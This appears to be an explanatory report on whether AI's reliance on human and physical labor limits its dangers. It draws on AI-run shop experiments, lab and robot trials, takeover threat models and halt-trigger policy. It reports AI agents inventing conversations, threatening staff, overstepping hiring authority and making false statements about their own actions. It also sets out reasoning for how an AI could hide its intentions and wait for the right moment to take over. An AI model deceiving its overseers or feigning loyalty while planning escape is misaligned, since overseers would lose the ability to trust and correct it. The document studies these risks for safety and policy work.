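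Restocking seems to have been easier for Claudius than the rest of running the shop, which lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also referred to a restocking conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and threatened to look for another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next day it promised to deliver products in person while wearing a blue blazer.

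Phase two used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, and better tools for tracking stock and customers. In its second *Project Vend* report (December 2025), Anthropic says that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared and that the business had expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching the price and delivery time before promising anything. A person still had to approve its purchases.

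Claudius was still bad at recruiting people. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic concluded that its agents still needed "a great deal of human support" to deliver goods, stack shelves and get them out of trouble with customers.

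In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It manages the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves while Luna handles prices, inventory and suppliers.

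Andon Labs has done much the same with a café. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, an agent advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. The two businesses are the clearest evidence that an AI system can recruit people for ongoing physical work. But at Andon Market, the workers' legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, so applicants have to trust a company rather than an AI agent. An agent would probably find it harder to hire people without a company to employ them.

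Luna has been better at hiring people than at managing them. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports scheduling mistakes and large, unnecessary orders within two weeks of the opening. The OECD's incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

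In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had stopped applying it, and it made the recommendation only after people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. They then reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal, Stan reports. One of Andon Labs' founders thought a human manager would have fired the worker much sooner.

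The remaining staff often have to make up for what Luna can't see. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview with a clerk who said it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because nobody would be left to watch the sales floor. Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asks him to remove it. The shop would presumably be worse off if he did exactly what Luna told him, so Luna relies on its staff partly for their common sense about the shop.

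By September Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to SFGate. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. That is a good reason to be wary of the company's account of Luna's successes, but the company had little reason to invent the mistakes, which make poor advertising. The losses don't show that delegation failed, since people opened the doors, stocked the shelves and painted the mural because an AI agent had arranged it. Luna mostly lacked memory and commercial judgment, and several stronger Claude models have come out since Sonnet 4.6.

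### Can AI advice replace manual skill?

Some physical work, such as stocking shelves, takes little training. For skilled work, an AI system could hire an expert, but experts are scarcer, cost more and are more likely to understand what the work is for. The system could choose from many more people if its advice could make up for a novice's lack of experience.

The research organization Active Site tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), it recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous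 requests. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without help from other people on five tasks that together represent the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The assessors who judged success didn't know which group a participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could range from a large disadvantage to a substantial benefit.

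Other results were more favorable to the models. In the task where the groups differed most, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The people with language models also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the language model group completed the step. In an analysis added after seeing the results, they combined the tasks and estimated that a language model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no benefit.

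The models seem to have helped modestly, but usually not enough. In one task, participants who used them sent in their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Video probably conveys some of what text leaves out, such as how fast a practiced person moves. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping.

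The trial is the best evidence on the question, but it is a weak guide to late 2026. Its models are more than a year old, and AI has improved a lot since then. It also tested AI only as an adviser, so the participants decided what to ask and when. An AI system in charge of the work could watch through a camera and interrupt as soon as something went wrong. That might help a novice much more, or the AI might have the same difficulty Luna had with the electrical cover.

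A smaller experiment, with a robot, found a bigger effect. In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

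With only two teams, one unusually able or unlucky person could account for much of the difference. Everyone on the team without Claude was used to working with it every day, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would other people. They would have done even worse without the hint the organizers eventually gave them about how to connect to the robot.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and reading its sensors, tasks for which the internet offered several methods and some wrong information. The team without Claude was quicker at writing a program to steer the robot, but its program was harder to use. Most of the work in Project Fetch was programming, so the experiment shows that AI can help people take control of a machine, but not that it can teach them manual skills. The results of the two experiments are consistent, since AI advice helped a lot when the obstacle was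 software and only a little when people also needed manual technique.

### Machines that take commands

A language model can direct a robot even if it can't control the robot's joints. In a common arrangement, the model chooses the next step, such as walking around behind a ball. A separate program, the controller, turns that step into motor commands and keeps adjusting them so that the robot doesn't fall over. A vision-language-action model such as RT-2 does both jobs itself.

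When a language model plans a task and a machine carries it out, the model can use physical skills that engineers have already built into the machine. It needs only a connection and a list of commands. Many drones and vehicles and most laboratory instruments already accept commands from software. The model is still limited by what the machine can do, so better planning won't enable a clumsy gripper to fold shirts.

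Anthropic repeated Project Fetch to see whether Claude could now do the programming without the researchers. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, ran three trials with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved Claude's commands and each move to the next task, but gave no other help. The results are for the tasks that Claude could attempt without holding the manufacturer's controller:

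| Who did the work | Four tasks that everyone completed | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four people without Claude | 361 minutes | Not completed |
| Four people with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Claude was about 19 times faster than the people it had helped less than a year earlier. Before the first experiment, Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1 on the tasks alone, and it had failed to connect to the robot. The company says it made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics in between.

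But Claude still couldn't get the robot to bring the ball back. It could position the robot behind the ball and knock it in roughly the right direction, but couldn't correct the robot's movements precisely enough as the ball rolled. People using a hand controller had managed to bring it back with some practice. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably write a successful program with more time and better supporting software, since a researcher with more robotics experience did. AI can now easily set up an unfamiliar machine but still has trouble using it delicately.

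An automated laboratory in Boston shows how much a model can do when the machines already work well. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and gave it the goal of making a test protein more cheaply, using cell extract instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with four stages:

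- GPT-5 designs a batch of mixtures.
- A checking program rejects designs that the laboratory couldn't carry out.
- Ginkgo's software turns the remaining designs into commands, and robots carry them out.
- The measurements go back to GPT-5, which designs the next batch.

Over six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in this way. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per liter. Of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the main rounds, only two turned out to have serious flaws after the robots had run them. The number was this low partly because the checking program had rejected other designs, and the researchers had to request twice as many as they needed to allow for those rejections.

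It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. At the reported yields, the cost per liter of mixture fell from about $1,676 to $1,283. The ingredients that GPT-5 could vary account for only about a sixth of that drop. The rest came from using less cell extract and DNA. According to the methods section, the amount of each was the same in every mixture, so the researchers appear to have chosen those amounts.

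The higher yield has several possible causes too. Halfway through, the researchers improved the cell extract and the DNA. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and the paper that described the previous record. Costs continued to fall in the last two rounds, after these changes, so GPT-5 itself probably contributed. Smith and colleagues also took the record figure from another group's published work, rather than testing that group's mixture alongside their own.

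People still did much of the physical work. They prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5's notes showed that identical mixtures were giving inconsistent results, Ginkgo's staff tested the liquids by hand and changed some of them so the machines could measure them more accurately. They bought ingredients GPT-5 suggested and ran some of the follow-up tests manually. They had also written all the programs that controlled the robots. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that laboratory work involves practical details that need experienced operators, and that the result covers only one protein and one production system.

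Even so, few people could have designed and run that many experiments in six months. The laboratory is well suited to delegation because every test has the same format, a failed test wastes only a tiny amount of liquid, and an instrument measures the result. In the earlier formula, d is close to 1. Most physical work isn't like that, and a plumber or a nurse would gain much less from a similar arrangement.

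### What still limits delegation

AI systems can already get shop work, simple errands and standardized laboratory tests done by delegating them to people and machines. In all of the successful experiments, though, the AI system had help from people who wanted it to succeed. Andon Labs paid Luna's staff and stepped in when it stopped applying its own rules, an Anthropic researcher approved Claude's commands, and Ginkgo's employees fixed problems with the liquids. Some of this supervision was a precaution, so the systems might have succeeded without it. But none of the experiments shows an AI system organizing skilled physical work over a long period without such support.

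Supervision is probably the limit that will weaken fastest, because it depends mainly on software. Remembering an attendance policy and recognizing an electrical cover are cognitive tasks, and AI is improving quickly at those. Manual skill will take longer to replace. Better advice may eventually help novices do skilled work, or better robots may make human workers unnecessary, but until then an AI system can most reliably get skilled work done by paying someone who already has the skill.

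Speed is harder to improve. If the physical steps take up a fraction f of a project's time, then even instant thinking can make the project no more than

1 / f

times faster. A project that spends a quarter of its time on physical steps can become at most four times faster, however clever the planner. Claude could set up the robot dog in minutes because almost all of that job was programming. The laboratory in Boston got around the limit partly by running many tests at once, with 78 different mixtures on each plate, yet six rounds still took six months. An AI system that directs people has the same option of hiring many of them at once, but only for work that it can divide up. Ten people can assemble ten bookcases in the time it takes one person to assemble one, but they can't assemble a single bookcase ten times as fast.

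People's willingness to do work for an AI depends on what they know and who is asking. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that some workers found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", while the clerk at Andon Market called Luna a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off. On RentAHuman, people applied in large numbers for small payments without knowing whether a person or a program was hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar judged that about one in six of the site's listings raised security concerns, such as fraud, and they note that workers see the task but not its purpose. Someone who would refuse to take part in a crime might unknowingly help by delivering a package. The review of AI agents therefore recommends that marketplaces screen combinations of harmless-looking tasks as well as individual tasks.

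## How far does dependence on human workers limit the danger?

Dependence on human workers protects against some harms much more than others. Builders can refuse to put up a weapons factory, but an AI system can carry out a cyberattack almost entirely by itself, because an attack that runs on computers already in use requires no physical work.

### Which harms need physical work?

Here are six harms that people fear from advanced AI, in rough order of the physical work they require:

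| Harm | New physical work | Could people prevent it by refusing to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Almost none | No, unless they shut down the computers involved |
| Mass persuasion | Almost none | No |
| Much faster AI research | Little at first, then more chips and power stations | Only in the long run |
| Taking control of a society whose people keep working | Some, mainly to enforce orders | Possibly, if enough of them refuse at once |
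| New weapons | Laboratory work and manufacturing | Often, if they know what the work is for |
| Permanently replacing humanity | A whole industrial base | Yes, until machines can do all the work |

The middle column counts only new work because every AI system already relies on a lot of routine work. Technicians replace failed servers and line crews keep the electricity on, usually without knowing what the software is doing. The agents in the Hugging Face incident didn't have to recruit any of them. This dependence can serve as a safeguard only if people notice an attack and then cut off computers that many others are probably using for something worthwhile.

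Faster AI research also begins on existing chips. Before it needs more, it may produce systems that are better at planning, persuasion and controlling robots, which would make the other harms easier to cause.

The need for human workers limits the danger from some weapons more than others. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2022), lists weak points in the argument that AI threatens human survival. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A system somewhat cleverer than a person would presumably need a similar workforce for a project of that size. But some weapons need far fewer people, and a malicious user may be willing to do the physical work.

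Replacing humanity permanently is a much larger job, because machines would have to do the mining, smelting, chipmaking and power generation, and repair one another. If they couldn't, an AI system that killed everyone would keep running only until something it needed broke.

### Several hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems limited to remote work could still overpower humanity. He considers only whether they could succeed, not why they would try. He imagines a system that "can do anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". It has no body and doesn't have to be more intelligent than a person.

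His argument depends on numbers. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first such system can use the same computers to run a great many copies. If training takes C operations and one copy uses r operations per second, the number of copies that can run for a year is

n = C / (r × 31.5 million),

since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, and assumed that the system would arrive around 2036. With C at 10^30 and r at 10^14, n is about 317 million, or "several hundred million" in his words. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so he thinks their number could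 quickly reach billions.

The estimate depends heavily on the size of the training run. If a company reached the same level of ability with a thousandth of the computing power, and each copy still needed as much computing power to run, the computers used for training would support only about 317,000 copies, roughly the workforce of one or two large technology companies. A system that arrives well before 2036 will probably have used less computing power in training than Karnofsky assumed, so there might be far fewer copies at first than he estimated, although the number could still grow.

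A reader objected that a company might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies of the AI. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative training run would probably pay as much again once it had worked. That seems right, and starting the growth he describes would take only a modest share of the world's computing power.

Karnofsky compares the AI copies to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. They could recruit people, make money and operate machines remotely, and he thinks so many copies would probably find some way to stop people from switching them off. All of this requires the copies to work together. Karnofsky considers it reasonably likely that they would share many goals if companies developed them by similar methods, but he doesn't try to prove it. Another reader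 thought that even a small difference in goals might end the cooperation between two powerful systems.

Some of Grace's objections to the case for AI risk support Karnofsky's emphasis on the number of AI systems. She argues that people owe their power mostly to shared knowledge and cooperation, and much less to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. By this reasoning, one clever AI system is not much of a threat, but hundreds of millions of them cooperating could be, because they would amount to a society of their own.

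Her other main point counts against him. What people can do in a society depends on the jobs, property and rights that others grant them, and AI systems may get none of these. If their earnings go to their owners, a very large number of them could work for years without gaining any power.

### Permits, ports and suspicious workers

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, could not accept one step in Karnofsky's argument, that AI systems would build enough military equipment to overpower civilization. In a discussion with readers, he asked what an AI system would do next if it had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers.

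A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers building killer robots would figure out what they were making, and some would report it. Building the factory on a deserted island would first require a port and an airport, which might take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. A network of small workshops could produce a lot of small arms, but a global war also requires heavy equipment.

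Lee admits that a superintelligent system might think of something he can't. He also imagines only a million workers, while Karnofsky imagines about 300 million. But the larger number wouldn't help much with these obstacles, because none of them comes from a shortage of thinking. Three hundred million remote workers would still need the permit and the port, and the construction crew could still call the police.

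This is a good argument against an AI system that has to build up its forces in secret, but Karnofsky mainly expects people to create huge numbers of AI systems themselves, because AI is profitable. They would put these systems to work throughout the economy, perhaps operating vehicles, robots and military drones. The factories making these machines would have permits, and their staff would have no reason to be suspicious, because the machines really would be for ordinary customers.

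Lee agrees that this would be dangerous, telling a reader that "if we put AI in charge of everything then we're in trouble" should it turn against people. He favors keeping weapons and other key infrastructure out of AI systems' control, which he thinks makes more sense than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. He and Karnofsky therefore disagree more about how much people will openly let an AI system control than about what it could build in secret.

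### Would people keep control of the machines?

People, such as applicants on RentAHuman, might help an AI system without knowing it. One of Lee's readers pointed out that warehouse workers already follow a computer's instructions about what to pack, and drivers follow a navigation app. Lee couldn't see how causing traffic jams could lead to taking over the world. The reader conceded that such methods probably wouldn't produce an army of robots, but thought they could still do serious political damage. Unwitting help is probably enough for tasks that look ordinary, but much less likely to be enough for an arms factory, which would be hard to disguise from the people inside it.

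Willing help is harder to prevent because it is so profitable. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. A manufacturer that insisted on human workers would soon have trouble competing.

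Governments would be under similar pressure. Binder expects that if one US state banned the robots, companies would build their factories in the next one. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. In its introduction to an interview with Binder, the research group Forethought describes his growth estimate as holding even under heavy regulation. If so, Lee's permits might stop a secret factory but do little to slow thousands of legal ones.

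Some people might hand over power because an AI system persuaded them to. Grace imagines a world in which AI systems own nothing and few people trust them, but they speak so movingly that people are constantly at risk of giving them power out of sympathy. Lee doubts that they would be so persuasive. In another discussion on Understanding AI, he argues that people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust, while an AI system "starts off with no friends". But people will take instructions from an employer who isn't a friend. The clerk at Andon Market takes them from Luna, whom he has never met in person, because a company pays him to.

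Lee's readers also discussed how governments might enforce human control. One suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another preferred to allow repair robots if an on-site operator controlled them, perhaps with ten robots per operator. The first reader replied that an inspector can check whether a robot has skillful hands much more easily than whether it has a wireless internet connection.

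One way to keep AI systems dependent on human workers would be to ban dexterous robots. The ban would have to be worldwide to be of much use, and the reader who suggested it admitted that the economic cost would be huge. A third reader thought that making AI systems want what people want would be cheaper in the long run, if anyone could work out how to do it.

### When would AI stop needing people?

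Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems and their machines to maintain and reproduce themselves without human labor. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes the milestone of a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This population includes the AI systems, the chips they run on, and the factories, power plants and robots that support them. It is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

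Managing without human workers would be extremely demanding for machines. Just to keep running, they would have to repair and eventually replace everything that wore out. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centers and power stations. In time they would run short of some materials and have to invent substitutes.

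Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already offered a related definition of AGI. According to Coinlive, he would call an AI system an AGI if, given a robot body, it could continue civilization on its own after all humans had disappeared. His definition concerns only the system's ability, since it assumes the body exists. Cotra's also depends on what people have already built. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes an AI system that could run power plants through robots but doesn't, because people have kept those jobs. If everyone died, it might not be able to build the robots before the power failed. She expects any such gap between what AI could run and what it does run to last no more than a couple of years, because she thinks AI companies and chipmakers will hurry to automate their own work.

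In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when a self-sufficient AI population will exist. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee bases his forecast on how slowly earlier robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. He suspects that repairs and low profits slowed their spread, and he expects the same for humanoids. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is useless to most employers. Even once a robot has all the necessary skills, he estimates that producing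 100 million or a billion of them would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra and the roboticist Russ Tedrake think software limits today's robots more than their bodies do.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which is what workers know but haven't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on much of this knowledge because doing so would be profitable and the systems to learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is fairly convincing for chip factories, where automation would relieve a costly shortage, but less so for the many obscure suppliers that nobody has much reason to automate.

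Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to sustain the world's AI systems, and she wants researchers to track that number as it falls. Once it reached the thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could keep the systems running. Lee doubts that the number could fall that far before the systems became fully self-sufficient, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't.

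A few tasks that machines can't do might not slow growth much. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move there from the other 19, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But the larger economy would still stop if all those workers did. People could therefore keep considerable leverage over an economy in which machines did 95% of the work, if they could act together.

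### Does dependence deter an AI system or only delay it?

If an AI system killed everyone before it was self-sufficient, it would also destroy itself. A system that wanted to survive and understood how much it relied on people would have a strong reason not to kill them. But that reason would last only as long as the reliance did, so the system might wait until it no longer needed people.

Let p₀ be the probability that an attempt to take over would succeed now, and p₁ the probability once the system had enough robots. Let h be the chance that, in the meantime, people discover its intentions or replace it with a newer model. If the system cares only about succeeding eventually, it does better to wait when

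(1 − h)p₁ > p₀.

With invented values of 10% for p₀ and 60% for p₁, the system should wait unless h is above 83%. It might behave well while it waits, and people could easily mistake its patience for loyalty. The inequality also suggests that a system expecting to be replaced soon might act early, when it would probably fail, and that failure could serve as a warning to everyone else.

Dependence on human workers wouldn't deter a system that didn't care about its own survival or that misjudged how much it needed people. It also wouldn't deter a person who used AI to attack others, or rule out a takeover in which people survive. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world and keep it while humans still did essential physical jobs.

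Lee accepts that something similar is theoretically possible at least a decade before robots can do everything people can. An AI system might run a whole society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did what it told them. He doesn't think people would put up with it. They would have bargaining power because the system couldn't replace them, but each worker who refused might be easy to punish unless many others refused at once.

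### How long would it take to build enough robots?

If dependence mainly causes a delay, the length of the delay matters. When the number of robots doubles every d years, growing from N₀ robots to N takes

T = d × log₂(N/N₀)

years. Suppose that N₀ is 100,000 and N is one billion, the upper end of Lee's range. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that pace continued, the total ever made would pass 100,000 in early 2027. Reaching a billion from there takes 13.3 doublings, and reaching ten million takes 6.6:

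| Doubling time | Years to ten million robots | Years to one billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Six months | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| One year | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Two years | 13.3 | 26.6 |

An AI system that could manage with a hundredth as many robots would save only half the time. Halving the doubling time, d, would save just as much, so most of the argument is about how short d could be.

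The fastest published estimate for human-run factories is a back-of-the-envelope calculation in Todd's January 2025 post, *How quickly could robots scale up?* The world produces 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kg at 1,500 kg each. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg, so converted car factories could make close to a billion robots a year even if they were half as efficient. Todd thinks reaching that output might take less than five years. If manufacturers couldn't convert car factories, and robot production doubled every year from 10,000, it would take about 17 years.

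But weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make. Denain and Rivière looked at the parts and found that precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would run out first. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 a year. They conclude that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Five to ten million is plausible, but more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Even their most optimistic figures are far below Todd's billion, though they cover only the three years after the surge.

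Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, focuses on such robots. It estimates that fully autonomous robots would at first double in number in about a year, compared with six years for the world's most recent doubling. One of its two methods starts from the value of US manufacturers' buildings and equipment, which is about twice what they produce in a year. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which Forethought shortens because the factories could run day and night and AI systems would manage them better.

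Binder reaches a similar figure with much more detailed data. He uses government tables that record what each of 402 US industries buys from the others, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if machines did all the work and nearly all output went into making more machines. Physical output would double in about a year, or in somewhat less than two years once he allows for construction time. The two results aren't fully independent, since Forethought credits Binder with suggesting the method based on factory equipment. Both describe what would be physically possible rather than what owners and governments would choose.

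Growth could speed up as robots became easier to make. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time then halves after every third one, growing from 100,000 robots to a billion takes a little under six years, instead of 13.3 at a constant rate. It takes about eight years if the doubling time halves after every fifth doubling, and only two if it halves after every one. These shorter times assume that nothing else runs short, but reducers and electricity seem likely to.

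None of these timelines starts until robots can do most of the jobs involved, and growth would be slower in the early years than in later ones. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time. A delay of between a few years and a little over a decade after capable robots arrive seems reasonable, though the shorter end would require AI to solve many manufacturing problems very quickly. The growth would be impossible to hide, but people might well welcome it as they would any other boom in cheap goods.

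### Physical experiments

An AI system might not need a billion robots if it could invent tiny machines that copy themselves. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories until they had developed partly biological machines of this kind, and she finds it hard to justify a very low probability for this. Forethought also expects very small machines eventually, and it suggests that physical labor might then double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But somebody would have to invent the machines first, which would probably take many experiments.

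Lee gives the example of a rocket. A million AI systems thinking 100 times faster than people could design one far sooner than a human team, but someone would still have to build and test it. He accepts that more computing power allows better simulations and fewer tests, but some tests would still be needed, because every simulation simplifies the world and only a test can show whether it left out something important. A supplier might also deliver a part that doesn't match its specifications.

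A reader replied that engineers use what they already know to get a new skyscraper design right the first time, rather than building one after another until one stays up. The reader added that an AI system could still run tests, as long as it needed few enough to outpace people. Both points are fair, but engineers can skip the prototypes because they have more than a century of experience with steel frames. The inventors of a new kind of self-copying machine would have no such experience, so they would need many more tests than the builders of a skyscraper.

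A discovery in biology shows how differently cognitive and physical work can progress. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. The system's function was still unknown in early October, CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude, though he did not allege deliberate copying.

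The search was fast because laboratories had already collected the DNA sequences. Researchers usually have to make an enzyme and test it to learn what it does. If that took four weeks of continuous work, the 21-hour search would have been only 3% of the project, and an instant search would have saved less than a day. The example doesn't measure the bottleneck very well, because a few weeks is not long in biology and the delay may have had other causes. AI systems may also learn to predict an enzyme's function well enough that researchers can skip most of the tests. Until then, an AI system has to wait for laboratory tests of its new ideas in biology, and as long as people run those tests, they have a chance to see what it is making.

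## Should a system that dominates only cognitive work trigger a halt?

Physical work slows an AI system down, and the delay might give people time to notice a dangerous system and stop it. A cognitive-only trigger would start a halt while most of that time remained, whereas an all-task trigger would let developers continue until robots also surpassed humans at physical tasks. To choose between them, a regulator needs to estimate when irreversible harm could happen and how long a halt takes to enforce.

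### The timing condition

A halt can't take effect on the day a system crosses the threshold. Testers have to confirm the result, officials have to order the halt, and inspectors have to find the chips on which a developer could carry on in secret. Let A be the date when a system meets the trigger, E the time that enforcement takes, and H the date when irreversible harm would otherwise happen. The trigger works only if

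A + E < H.

Irreversible harm means something like human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. A cyberattack that shuts hospitals for a week is terrible, but a country can recover from it.

Suppose a system meets the cognitive-only threshold in September 2027 and the all-task threshold in November 2030, and enforcement takes 12 months in both cases. The halt would take effect in September 2028 under the cognitive-only rule and in November 2031 under the all-task rule.

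| When the harm would happen | Cognitive-only trigger | All-task trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2028 | Too late | Too late |
| Between September 2028 and November 2031 | In time | Too late |
| After November 2031 | In time, but 38 months earlier than needed | In time |
| Never | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, but starts 38 months later |

These dates are illustrative. They are the median Metaculus forecasts for "weakly general" and "general" AI, and neither question describes a system that outperforms people at most work. The 12-month delay is an assumption. The forecasts also change a lot. In late October 2025, the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) showed medians of October 2027 and June 2033, which would put the two triggers 68 months apart. Manifold, a play-money betting site, has a copy of the general question, *When will the first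 general AI system be devised*, with an expected date in 2036.

If enforcing a halt takes equally long under both rules, the enforcement time affects when the 38-month window starts and ends, but not how long it lasts. For example, governments that had registered AI chips in advance might enforce a halt in three months, and the window would then run from December 2027 to February 2031.

Enforcement will probably get harder, though. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which explains MIRI's draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that intelligence agencies and police locate chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely hardware is to spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that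 the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for another 38 months, inspectors would have about 18 times as much new capacity to track each quarter. If enforcement took 24 months by then, the all-task halt would take hold in November 2032 and the window would grow to 50 months.

Officials also have to learn when a system has met the trigger. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in early November a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing by the third day of its run. Inspectors who tested only public models would have missed it. The new agency that Sanders and Casar propose would help, because it would monitor leading AI systems at every stage of their life.

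The example assumes that every country halts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years. A halt by the United States alone in September 2028 might therefore postpone harm due in 2029 by only about half a year.

### The case for a cognitive-only trigger

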